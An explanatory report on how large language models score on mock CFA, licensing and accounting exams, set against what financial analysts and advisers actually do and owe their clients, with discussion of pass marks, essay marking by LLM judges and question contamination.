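# Large language models as financial analysts: exam results, analyst work and the reliability of AI investment advice

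## What financial analysts and advisers do, and how they qualify

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce answers, analysis or code in response to written requests. In finance, they have begun to do some of the work of analysts and advisers. They automate parts of investment research, such as analysing a company's earnings, and members of the public ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to do with their savings. LLMs also pass mock versions of the investment profession's hardest exams. How much this matters to a saver depends on what analysts and advisers do and how much of that work the exams cover.

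### Two jobs

A financial analyst studies companies and securities (shares, bonds and other tradable investments) and judges what they are worth. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Financial Analysts* (August 2026), analysts assess a company's value and growth prospects from its financial statements, meet its managers, follow business trends and write reports with recommendations. They work in banks, pension funds, insurance companies and other businesses.

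A personal financial adviser's work begins with a meeting about the client's goals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors*. The adviser then recommends investments or selects them on the client's behalf, explains the risks, and monitors the account, changing the plan when the client marries or has a child, for example. The work also covers taxes, insurance and retirement.

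An analyst can recommend buying a share while an adviser tells a client to sell it, and both can be right, because the analyst is assessing the share and the adviser is assessing what suits the client. Suppose a supermarket chain's annual results show that unsold stock has grown faster than sales, which is often a bad sign. An analyst asks the finance director about it and learns that the chain filled a new warehouse just before the year ended. She leaves her profit forecast unchanged and rates the share a buy. An adviser reads her report the same week. His client is a store manager at the chain who retires next year and holds most of her savings in its shares, so he advises her to sell half of them.

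The Bureau counted 443,100 analyst jobs and 299,400 adviser jobs in the United States in 2025. Over ten years, it expects analyst jobs to grow by 7% and adviser jobs by only 1%. It says AI tools for financial advice may moderate demand for advisers, though it expects many people to keep using human advisers for complicated questions. It gives no such warning for analysts, which is a little surprising because the best-known finance exams that LLMs pass are the Chartered Financial Analyst exams.

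### The CFA charter

CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, runs those exams and awards the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter. CFA Institute (2026) reports more than 200,000 charterholders. Candidates take three exams in order, and successful candidates report studying over 300 hours on average for each.

Level I tests terms, concepts and formulas. According to CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level I exam*, it has 180 stand-alone multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers, and candidates have about 90 seconds per question. In one sample question, candidates choose which of three items is most likely part of gross domestic product. Wrong answers are not penalized, so a candidate who guessed every answer would expect to get about 60 right. Ethics has the largest weight of the ten topics, at 15 to 20% of the exam.

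Level II questions come in groups of four, each group based on a vignette, a written case about a company, a portfolio or an investor. According to CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level II exam*, candidates must answer from the information in the case, so they have to pick out the relevant facts before applying a formula.

Level III also uses cases, but candidates write some of the answers. CFA Institute calls these constructed-response questions, or essays, though many need only a few lines. One example in CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level III exam* asks the candidate to name which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and justify the choice. Another asks which of three benchmark indices best suits a client's investment policy statement (the document that records the client's goals and limits), and why each of the other two fits less well. The exam has eleven multiple-choice sets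 and eleven essay sets, worth 12 points each. CFA Institute is trying out one set of each kind and does not score it, which leaves 120 points for each format. About a third of the exam covers a pathway that the candidate picks: portfolio management, private markets or private wealth. The private wealth pathway is largely about advising rich families, so the analysts' exam also covers some of the work that advisers do.

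| | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 180 single multiple-choice | 88 multiple-choice on 22 cases | 44 multiple-choice on 11 cases, plus 11 essay sets |
| Aim, in CFA Institute's words | Learn and describe | Analyze and evaluate | Integrate and apply |
| Time | 4 h 30 min | 4 h 24 min | 4 h 24 min |
| Average pass rate over ten years | 41% | 45% | 52% |

The pass rates, from CFA Institute's *CFA Program exam information*, rise from level to level. The higher rate at Level III does not show that the exam is easier, because everyone who takes it has already passed Levels I and II. In February 2026, 11,269 people took Level III and half of them passed.

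CFA Institute's *Where Theory Meets Practice* explains that machines mark the multiple-choice answers and charterholders mark the essays. Some of the marking rules matter when testing an LLM. A correct number earns full credit without a formula, and a wrong one may earn part of the credit if the candidate shows the steps. If a question asks for two reasons and the candidate gives five, the markers read only the first two. LLMs tend to write at length, so a researcher who credited the best two of five would be marking the model more leniently than human candidates are marked.

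Candidates sit the CFA exam in person at supervised test centres, so almost all published results for LLMs come from mock exams, which are practice papers that imitate the real one. CFA Institute tells candidates whether they passed but does not publish the minimum passing score, so researchers have to estimate it.

The charter requires more than passing the exams. Candidates must complete at least one Practical Skills Module at each level, on a subject such as financial modelling or Python programming. A module takes 10 to 20 hours, and under CFA Institute's *CFA Program Practical Skills Modules (PSM)*, a candidate who skips it forfeits the exam result and must pay to sit the exam again. According to CFA Institute's *How to become a CFA Charterholder*, candidates also need 4,000 hours of work experience over at least 36 months, either making investment decisions or producing work that informs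 them. They need two professional references if one comes from an active member of the local CFA society, and three otherwise. They must then join CFA Institute and attest every year that they abide by its code of ethics.

In *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, a post for CFA Institute's blog, Michinori Kanokogi (2026), a charterholder who began studying for the exams as an IT engineer at an asset manager, recalls that passing all three levels did not make him a good analyst. He learned judgement later, from the market, from painful mistakes and from working with great investors. CFA Institute regularly surveys practitioners about what they do and updates the curriculum to match, so he sees the curriculum as the profession's continuing attempt to write down what its members need to know. He thinks LLMs have mastered all of that, and that "the critical part is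 what we have not written down." The charter's requirement of 4,000 hours of work experience is a fairly crude proxy for this unwritten part, because CFA Institute checks the hours, the kind of work and the references but does not grade the candidate's decisions.

### Credentials and licences

The CFA charter is a credential, which means a professional body certifies that someone is competent and lets that person use its letters. A licence is legal permission to do the work. Many analysts need neither. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes certification as not always required, and only some analyst positions call for a licence. The rules are stricter for advisers in the United States who buy or sell securities or insurance for clients, or who give specific investment advice. They may need several licences, depending on the products. They must also register with state regulators if their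 firm is small, or with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it is large.

The usual exam for people who give investment advice is the Series 65. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), a group of state and provincial regulators, owns the exam, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, runs it. The exam has 130 scored questions, and candidates must get 92 right (about 71%) in three hours, according to FINRA's *Series 65*. Anyone can enrol without an employer by paying a $187 fee. NASAA warns candidates that passing does not give them the right to do business until a state has granted them a licence or registration.

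The Series 65 is much less demanding than the CFA exams, but it is the one that counts toward legal permission to give investment advice. Scoring 130 out of 130 on a practice paper would not bring an LLM any closer to that permission.

### What the client is owed

Licensed professionals take on duties to their clients, including suitability, the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's goals, finances and tolerance for loss. Under FINRA's Rule 2111, a broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer, after making a reasonable effort to learn the customer's age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Asking the customer is usually a reasonable effort. If the customer declines to answer, the broker may not assume the missing information and must consider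 whether the rest is enough to support a recommendation. FINRA notes that the rule does not apply where a newer SEC standard, Regulation Best Interest, does, and that standard covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The list in Rule 2111 is still a useful summary of what someone has to know about a person before advising them.

Fiduciary duty is an adviser's legal duty to act in the client's best interest. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice that is in the client's best interest, given the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser who earns a commission on only one of two funds has a conflict,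 and disclosing the commission does not excuse recommending the worse fund. FINRA applies its suitability standard to one recommendation at a time, while the SEC holds that fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship.

Both depend on how much risk the client should take, which in turn depends on the client's risk tolerance and risk capacity. Risk tolerance is how much loss a client is willing to bear, and risk capacity is how much the client can afford to bear. Morningstar's *Risk Tolerance and Risk Capacity* describes a couple saving for a house they want to buy in a year. They know from experience that falling markets do not frighten them, so their tolerance is high. But shares lose money in about 20% of twelve-month periods (an earlier version, Morningstar's *What's the difference between risk tolerance and risk capacity?*, puts it at about a quarter). A loss that year would force the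 couple to change their plans, so their capacity is low.

Professionals also confuse attitude to risk with capacity for loss. FINRA's guidance combines them, defining risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money. *Assessing suitability*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), treats them as separate things that an adviser has to find out. In a 2011 paper, the UK regulator found that most advisers and investment managers considered a customer's attitude to risk, but many failed to take proper account of capacity for loss. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, "risk capacity", "capacity for loss" and "ability to bear loss" all appear as loose labels for the same idea.

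### Language models, reasoning and agents

An LLM produces its reply one short piece of text at a time, computing each piece from the request and everything it has written so far, so it helps to have the model write out its working. Suppose a client wants to draw $50,000 a year in today's money from a $1.2 million portfolio indefinitely, with inflation at 2%, and asks what return the portfolio needs. A model that has to give the figure at once has no written intermediate results to use. If the user asks for the steps first, the model can write that $50,000 is 4.17% of $1.2 million, that the portfolio must also grow by 2% a year to keep up with prices, and that 1.0417 times 1.02 is 1.0625, so the required return is 6.25%. Each step can use the results already written. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. An error in an early step still carries through to the answer.

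A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers, without a prompt to do so. LLMs first passed a mock CFA Level III exam with essays in 2025. The researchers, from New York University's business school and the wealth-management company GoodFin, credited both reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompting, according to InvestmentNews' *AI models pass CFA Level III exam in minutes* (2025).

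A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. A mock CFA exam becomes a benchmark when researchers give the same paper to several models and mark the answers in the same way. An agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as search, spreadsheets or a brokerage account, to carry out a multi-step task. Asked to value a supermarket chain, an agent might download the annual report, copy the figures into a spreadsheet, build a forecast and write a memo. This is much closer to an analyst's daily work than an exam is, but a small error can also affect more of the later steps.

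### From an exam score to someone's savings

A model's exam score is several steps away from what happens to the store manager's savings, and a model can do well at one step and badly at the next. In analyst work, it has to find the odd jump in unsold stock in a long annual report, instead of being given the key facts in a short case. Next it has to forecast, and even a perfect reading of the accounts may not help much because the share price already reflects what other investors think of them. Personal advice also depends on the store manager's retirement date and the shares she already owns, which she may not think to mention to a chatbot. She then decides what to do, and may follow a bad answer or ignore a good one. The last step is legal responsibility if she loses money. A registered adviser owes her a fiduciary duty, but what a chatbot's maker owes her depends on where regulators draw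 the line around advice.

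## How language models score on finance exams

ChatGPT could not pass a mock CFA Level I exam in 2023. By December 2025, models from five companies were passing mock versions of all three levels, and the best of them got more than 97% of the Level I questions right. The older scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The early studies still matter for their methods, and especially for their estimates of the pass mark, which later researchers adopted.

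### The first tests

Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Most of the researchers worked at the bank J.P. Morgan. CFA Institute does not release past papers, so the team used five mock Level I exams and two mock Level II exams. They left out Level III because its essays would have needed expert markers.

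Each model answered the questions with zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the question, while in few-shot prompting it first sees two to ten solved questions.

Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT got between 58% and 63% of the Level I questions right, and between 46% and 48% at Level II. GPT-4 got 73% to 75% at Level I and 57% to 61% at Level II. Random guessing would score about 33%. Both models did worse at Level II, and Callanan and colleagues point to the format as a reason. The Level II prompts were roughly ten times as long because each included a case. They also contained about three tables for every two questions, while at Level I about one question in six had a table.

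Asking the models to write out their steps helped less than the researchers expected. On Level I, it lowered ChatGPT's score slightly, from 58.8% to 58.0%. The researchers examined the questions that a model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it wrote out its steps. In over half of ChatGPT's cases, the model lacked the knowledge it needed, so it wrote down a false assumption and based the rest of its answer on it. A direct answer was an educated guess with at least a one-in-three chance of being right. On Level II, however, writing out the steps raised GPT-4's score from 57.4% to 61.4%. The steps seem to help a model find the relevant facts in a long case.

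### What counts as a pass

Whether 61.4% is a pass depends on the minimum passing score, which CFA Institute does not publish. It sets the score separately for each exam, after a panel of charterholders has judged how hard the questions are. Callanan and colleagues estimated it from what candidates wrote on Reddit about their results. They put the average Level I pass mark at 65% in December 2019 and about 71% in February 2021. For June 2019, they estimated 62.8% for Level II and 57.4% for Level III.

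The team derived pass criteria from this that most later studies reuse. A model passes Level I with at least 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic, and Level II with at least 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. For Level III, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts, a figure taken from 300Hours, a website for CFA candidates.

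The topic minimums are probably stricter than the real exam's, because the Reddit reports suggest that a candidate could score below 50% in three or four Level I topics and still pass by doing well in the others. The overall thresholds could be off by several points, and they change from one sitting to the next. A model that scores 61% has a decent chance of passing Level II but could fail, while the exact threshold doesn't affect whether a model that scores 94% passes.

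By these criteria, ChatGPT failed both levels with every kind of prompt, and GPT-4 passed Level I with every kind. At Level II, GPT-4 passed when it wrote out its steps and when it saw solved examples, with a best score of 61.9% in the version that Callanan and colleagues published in 2024. Callanan and colleagues called its zero-shot result of 57.4% undetermined. That was generous, since the model missed the overall threshold and scored below 50% in three topics, including 36% in portfolio management. Later authors, including Patel and colleagues, often write that GPT-4 passed Level I and failed Level II, but this is true only of the zero-shot result.

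### Level III and its essays

In 2024 Mahmoud Mahfouz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, extended the tests to Level III. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed Levels I and II. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o scored 88.1% at Level I and 76.7% at Level II, according to a later comparison by Patel and colleagues. At Level III it scored 63.4% on the multiple-choice questions but only 46.2% on the written answers, where ChatGPT scored 17.4%. GPT-4o's Level III average of 54.8% was below even the lowest estimate of the pass mark.

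The first passes at Level III came a year later, in a study by the New York University and GoodFin team. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, gave 23 models 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions from AnalystPrep, a company that sells practice exams. The essay questions came from 11 cases and were worth 149 points. The researchers averaged the multiple-choice and essay scores, as the real exam does. GPT-4.1 marked the essays, and a certified human grader also marked all 43 answers from each model under one prompting strategy.

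They compared three prompting strategies. The first was plain zero-shot prompting. The second, Self-Discover, has the model list the kinds of reasoning a problem needs, adapt them to the case, carry them out and check the result. The third combines chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency, which means sampling several answers to the same question and choosing one.

Self-consistency answers a multiple-choice question by vote. The researchers send the model the same question three or five times, with settings that make its reasoning vary between attempts. The most common answer among A, B and C is chosen, and a tie goes to the letter that came up first.

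Averaged over the models, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 61.8% with zero-shot prompts, 69.1% with a majority vote over three step-by-step attempts and 69.6% with a vote over five. If a model had a 70% chance of getting a question right on each attempt and its errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three attempts and 84% with five. The measured gain from extra attempts was much smaller, so most errors were probably not random slips. A vote can correct a slip in arithmetic, but a model that has the wrong formula will tend to use it every time. The study has no result for a single step-by-step attempt, so its data don't show how much of the gain over zero-shot came from the steps and how much from the voting.

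Voting does not work for essays, because no two are the same, so the model writes three or five complete answers, rates each from 0 to 10 and submits the highest-rated one for marking. This relies on the model recognising its own best work. The average score rose modestly, from 57.4% with zero-shot prompts to 60.4% with three drafts and 61.0% with five. Self-Discover did fairly well on multiple choice, at 68.6%, but scored only 46.3% on essays. Shetty and colleagues suspect that its elaborate planning does not suit the short, precise answers that earn marks.

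OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall score, 79.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.3% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.9%. Each score combines the model's results from its best strategy for multiple choice and its best strategy for essays. o4-mini, for example, used Self-Discover for the multiple-choice questions and three drafts for the essays. Nobody could know the best pairing in advance without an answer key, so the scores are slightly inflated. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference is small, since it scores 75.1% using self-consistency for both question types.

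Most of the leading models scored between 71% and 77% on multiple choice. Each of the 60 questions was worth 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between 75% and 76.7% is one question. Scores differed more on the essays, where reasoning models averaged 73.7% and the others 61.9%.

Shetty and colleagues use 63% as the pass mark in some places and 65% in others. Among the leading models they list, the choice affects only the result of Palmyra-fin, a model trained for finance, which scored 63.4%. Palmyra-fin came last in that list, which counts slightly against the case for specialised financial models.

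### Giving the model the textbook

In September 2025, Yao, Wang and colleagues tested whether the official curriculum would help three OpenAI models answer CFA exam questions (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*). The models were GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and the smaller reasoning model o3-mini. The 1,560 multiple-choice questions came from 15 of CFA Institute's own mock exams, five for each level.

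The researchers first asked the questions without giving the model any help. Then they repeated the test with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model summarised each question in up to 50 words and listed five to ten keywords. A search program used these to find five passages in the CFA curriculum, and the model answered with those passages in its prompt.

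| | Level I | Level II | Level III (multiple choice only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alone | 78.6% | 59.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, with curriculum | 79.4% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| o3-mini, alone | 87.6% | 79.8% | 70.9% |
| o3-mini, with curriculum | 88.3% | 84.3% | 76.4% |
| o1, alone | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.1% |
| o1, with curriculum | 94.8% | 91.4% | 87.7% |

Access to the curriculum made almost no difference at Level I, where the models already knew most of the material. At Level III it raised o1's score by 8.6 points, or 19 questions out of 220. Human candidates sit the exam without their books, so the scores with the curriculum are not comparable to theirs. The scores suggest that many of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge, which Yao and colleagues also found when they sorted o1's remaining mistakes at Levels II and III.

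GPT-4o scored very differently at Level II in two studies. Yao and colleagues got 59.6% without the curriculum, a narrow fail. Three months later, Patel and colleagues got 71.6% from a model of the same name. Both studies used CFA Institute's 2025 practice material, and neither result came from a prompt that asked for steps. The version of the model, the wording of the prompt or the particular questions might explain the 12-point gap, but neither study shows which. Differences of a few points between models tested in different studies therefore mean very little.

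### All three levels in one study

Patel and colleagues tested nine models on all three levels of the CFA exam in December 2025. They used 980 questions from eight mock exams, with three exams at Level I (540 questions), two at Level II (176) and three at Level III (264, half of them written). The Level I and II exams came from CFA Institute, and the Level III exams came from AnalystPrep. Another model, o4-mini, marked the written answers. For each model, the table gives the higher of its scores with zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts.

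| Model (year of the version tested) | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (2025) | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 96.7% | 94.3% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 94.8% | 89.8% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
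| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| ChatGPT (2024) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 44.4% |

Patel and colleagues' abstract lists Gemini 3.0 Pro's record 97.6% as a Level II score, but their results table and conclusion list it as a Level I score. The best Level II score is GPT-5's 94.3%.

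The gain of more than 20 points from GPT-4 in 2023 to Gemini 3.0 Pro comes from better models, not easier exams. Patel and colleagues ran the old models on the newer exams with zero-shot prompts. ChatGPT scored 58.9% at Level I and GPT-4 scored 73.3%, almost exactly their 2023 scores (58.8% and 73.2%). The newer exams were therefore about as hard for these models, although only 22% of the Level I questions need a calculation, compared with 42% in the set that Callanan and colleagues used.

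With chain-of-thought prompts, xAI's Grok 4 answered 518 of the 540 Level I questions correctly (95.9%). Its weakest topic was ethics, where it got 71 of 81 right (88%). It passes Level I because both scores are far above the thresholds of 70% overall and 60% per topic.

At Level II, Grok 4 answered 152 of 176 questions correctly, or 86.4%. Passing required 60% overall and at least 50% in each of the ten topics. Grok 4 got at least 83% in nine topics but only 54% in ethics (13 of 24). It passed, but with two more wrong answers in ethics it would have had 46% in that topic and failed, despite scoring 85% overall. Level III required only an average of 63% across its two halves. Grok 4 got 78.0% on multiple choice and 80.2% on the written answers, for an average of 79.1%.

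By the same calculation, GPT-4 averages 62.0% at Level III and fails by one point. GPT-4o passes with 67.8%, although it clearly failed in the 2024 study. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to newer mock exams and a later version of GPT-4o.

The models' weak spots are fairly specific. GPT-5 answered all 43 quantitative questions correctly at Level I, but at Level III it missed 9 of the 12 multiple-choice questions on performance measurement, which means judging an investment manager's results. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 8 of the same 12. Neither model did better than chance on these questions, though twelve are too few to measure a skill precisely.

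Asking models to reason step by step has also become less useful on multiple-choice questions, presumably because reasoning models do so anyway. Gemini 3.0 Pro did slightly worse with chain-of-thought prompts at all three levels. On the written answers, its score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% with them, though some of that gain may be because LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher scores.

### CFA-style questions in 2026

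As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for the newest models on a full set of mock CFA exams with essays. The latest study to cover all three levels that way is by Patel and colleagues, and its most recent model dates from November 2025. Newer CFA results come from large sets of questions similar to those on the exams.

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii et al., May 2026) reports scores for two models from early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On questions in the style of Levels I, II and III, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.8%, 91.8% and 82.4%, while GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, 69.6% and 65.1%. GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 87.4%, 88.7% and 80.2%. A drop this large from one version to the next looks more like an effect of the test settings than a loss of knowledge, especially since the two GPT models scored almost the same on several other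 financial benchmarks in the study.

*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the largest set of exam-style finance questions so far, with 10,198 multiple-choice items. About three quarters are in the style of the CFA exams. The rest imitate the exams for the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate, a credential for people who manage risk at banks and funds. The questions come from preparation materials and include no official exam content. Four reviewers with finance qualifications checked them, and the team keeps about half private so that they do not end up in models' training data.

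The best of 17 models answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. That probably understates what the model can do, because 2,573 of the questions lost the case or table they refer to when the researchers separated them from their original sets. Lin and colleagues therefore also report results on the 7,625 complete questions, 47 of which all 17 models got wrong.

They also tried retrieval, but their program fetched functions for financial calculations instead of textbook passages. This corrected hundreds of wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, so the net effect was small or negative. They then trained a filter to decide when to use retrieval. The filter used it on 7.9% of the private questions and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.2%. The contrast with o1's 8.6-point gain at Level III suggests that retrieval helps when it supplies material the model lacks, and can do harm when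 the model is already reasoning correctly.

### Accounting, licensing and planning exams

Researchers have studied other finance exams much less. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues still listed the FRM certificate and the certified public accountant (CPA) exam as tests for future work.

The main study of US securities licensing exams is by Fairhurst and Greene (2025), who tested LLMs on exams from FINRA and NASAA, the bodies behind the Series 65. Yao and colleagues consider those exams a weaker test of financial reasoning than the CFA, because they mostly cover regulatory compliance and communication with clients. But regulators want advisers to know these subjects, so a licensing exam may be more relevant to a chatbot that talks to savers.

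Accounting exams depend heavily on national law. Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions from India's chartered accountancy exams. They concluded that the models still needed to improve at quantitative analysis and at interpreting the law accurately.

In *RealFin*, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on English CFA questions and Chinese CPA questions, after removing from some of them a condition needed for the answer. GPT-5.1-mini did best on the original CFA questions but was weak on the Chinese accounting ones, particularly on complex calculations with a missing condition. In *FIRE*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a broader mix of financial certificates and found consistently high scores, with Gemini 3.0 Pro the strongest of the general-purpose models.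 They think standard formats and easily available training data probably helped.

The best evidence on current models comes from *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), which uses 321 questions from six Japanese exams held between May and August 2026. According to the models' developers, their training data ends before the exams took place, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training. The researchers tested 12 models three times each, without web access. The table shows Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the best of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

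| Exam | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA, first stage | 93 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Tax accountant | 40 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 48.1% |
| Financial planning, Level 1 written | 65 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.7% |
| Bank counter services, Level 1 | 66 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| Nissho bookkeeping, Level 1 | 24 | 100.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Zensho bookkeeping, Level 1 | 33 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.9% |

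Of these exams, the financial planning exam is closest to an adviser's work. One part covers pensions, insurance, tax planning and inheritance. Another has questions about a particular household, such as what pension its members will receive or how much inheritance tax they will owe. Claude Fable 5 got every question right in all three runs.

The first stage of the CPA exam is multiple choice and covers accounting, auditing and company law. The tax accountant exam, which was the hardest for every model, has no multiple-choice questions. It requires essays on tax law and long calculations on forms with up to about 40 blanks. Another LLM scores each essay by the share of the answer key's main points it covers. Sugiura and colleagues weight all the questions in an exam equally, so a score of 79.4% is not the mark a human examiner would have given.

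Most errors came from missing knowledge, and calculation errors were rare. Every model improved when the researchers let it search the web and run programs, and the open-weight models closed much of the gap with Claude Fable 5. The best of them trailed it by 12 points overall without these tools and by about 4 with them.

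## What an exam score does and does not show

A model that scores 97% on a mock Level I exam has answered 97 of every 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. This shows competence in finance only if the marking is sound, the model did not see the questions in training, the high average hides no serious gap, and a pass means the same thing for a model as for a person. The first two conditions are better supported than the last two.

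### The hidden pass mark

Since February 2025, CFA Institute has given candidates a score on its own scale. According to its *Understanding your exam results*, the Level I scale runs from 1000 to 1900 and the pass mark is always 1600. The number of correct answers needed to pass varies slightly with the difficulty of each exam version, and CFA Institute does not publish it, so the new scores do not replace outside estimates such as those of 300Hours.

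The pass mark is meant to reflect how a barely qualified candidate would do. A panel of charterholders goes through the exam question by question, and each member estimates how a "just-qualified candidate" would do, according to CFA Institute. If the panel expects 70 out of 100 such candidates to get a question right, that question in effect adds 0.7 to the pass mark. The members revise their estimates after a discussion, and again after seeing how the real candidates did. The Board of Governors then decides the pass mark.

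o4-mini scored 79.1% on Level III, so it would pass whether Shetty and colleagues use a pass mark of 63% or 65%, and even if the real mark were 75%.

CFA Institute confirms that the real exam has no topic minimums, as the Reddit reports suggested, so Grok 4's narrow pass in Level II ethics would not have mattered. Ethics gets special treatment only when a candidate's overall score is very close to the pass mark, where the ethics answers can decide the result. A model well above the mark could get most of the ethics questions wrong and still pass.

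The Level III papers came from AnalystPrep, and Patel and colleagues warn that the cases in these papers may be simpler than the real ones and the wrong options easier to spot. However, all six of the newest models they tested scored lower on AnalystPrep's multiple-choice questions than on the official Level II material, so the papers were at least not easy for the models.

Some of the lost marks may be due to errors in the answer key. One question asks for the carried interest (the fund manager's share of the profits) on a $200 million fund that returns $500 million over ten years. The manager gets 20% of any profit above a hurdle of 8% a year, not compounded. The key subtracts a hurdle of $160 million from a total return of $240 million and takes 20% of the difference, which gives $16 million. It does not explain the $240 million. The profit is $300 million before management fees and $260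 million after them. GPT-5 used $260 million, but it also lowered the hurdle because investors got some of their money back in year 5. It answered $32 million and received one point out of three. With GPT-5's profit and the key's hurdle, the answer would be $20 million.

### Who marks the essays

Marking is a bigger worry for the essays, because LLMs did most of it. LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, perhaps because these have more chances to include the points that earn credit in a marking guide. Long answers also look thorough, and a judge may overlook contradictions in them. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the instructions to the judge, o4-mini, mentioned reasoning quality and clear communication as well as the marking guide, so style could affect the marks.

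Their results fit this suspicion but don't prove it. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Grok 4's written score rose from 71.2% to 80.2% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 73.4% to 79.0%. Neither model improved with the same prompt on the Level III multiple-choice questions, where a longer answer can't earn more marks. But written steps can also earn partial credit from human markers, and GPT-5's written score did not change.

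In the study by Shetty and colleagues, a human grader and GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same mark to about 70% of the 989 answers they both marked. The human's average mark was 68.4%, 5.6 points higher than GPT-4.1's 62.8%. GPT-4.1 gave higher marks than the human to only three models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers offer two possible explanations for the judge's strictness. They had instructed it to be strict and follow the marking guide exactly, and the model answers in the guide were shorter than what the LLMs wrote. Length may therefore help or hurt, depending on the instructions. GPT-4.1 also did not favour its own essays when it was the judge. They had the widest gap of all between the two scores, with 54.4% from GPT-4.1 and 68.5% from the human.

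A single human grader's marks are not definitive either. On the real exam, a second charterholder re-marks everything written by roughly the middle 30% of candidates, and a third round settles the parts where the two marks differ. Shetty and colleagues had no second human grader, so their study cannot show whether 70% agreement is low or normal for such essays.

The table shows how much the scores depend on the choice of marker. Each overall score is the average of the essay mark and the model's best multiple-choice score.

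| Model (2025) | Essays, LLM judge | Essays, human | Overall, LLM judge | Overall, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% | 83.2% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 81.9% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.2% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | 77.9% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.1% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 67.0% |

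The ranking changes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro overtaking o4-mini, but every model passes whether the judge or the human grader marks the essays, even with a 65% pass mark. With 75% on multiple choice, o4-mini needed only 55% on the essays to reach that mark. The judge would have had to overrate its essays by 28 points to turn a fail into a pass, and the human grader scored them about three points lower than the judge did. DeepSeek-R1's pass is much less secure, because it clears 65% by only about two points.

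### Could the questions have leaked?

A model that saw a question and its answer in training may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem, which researchers call contamination. Shetty and colleagues argue that AnalystPrep's paywall makes this much less likely. The paywall does keep out the programs that collect web pages for training data, but any of AnalystPrep's more than 100,000 candidates could post a practice question on a public forum to ask for an explanation. The next model may then train on the whole thread. Patel and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination through paraphrased questions and online discussions.

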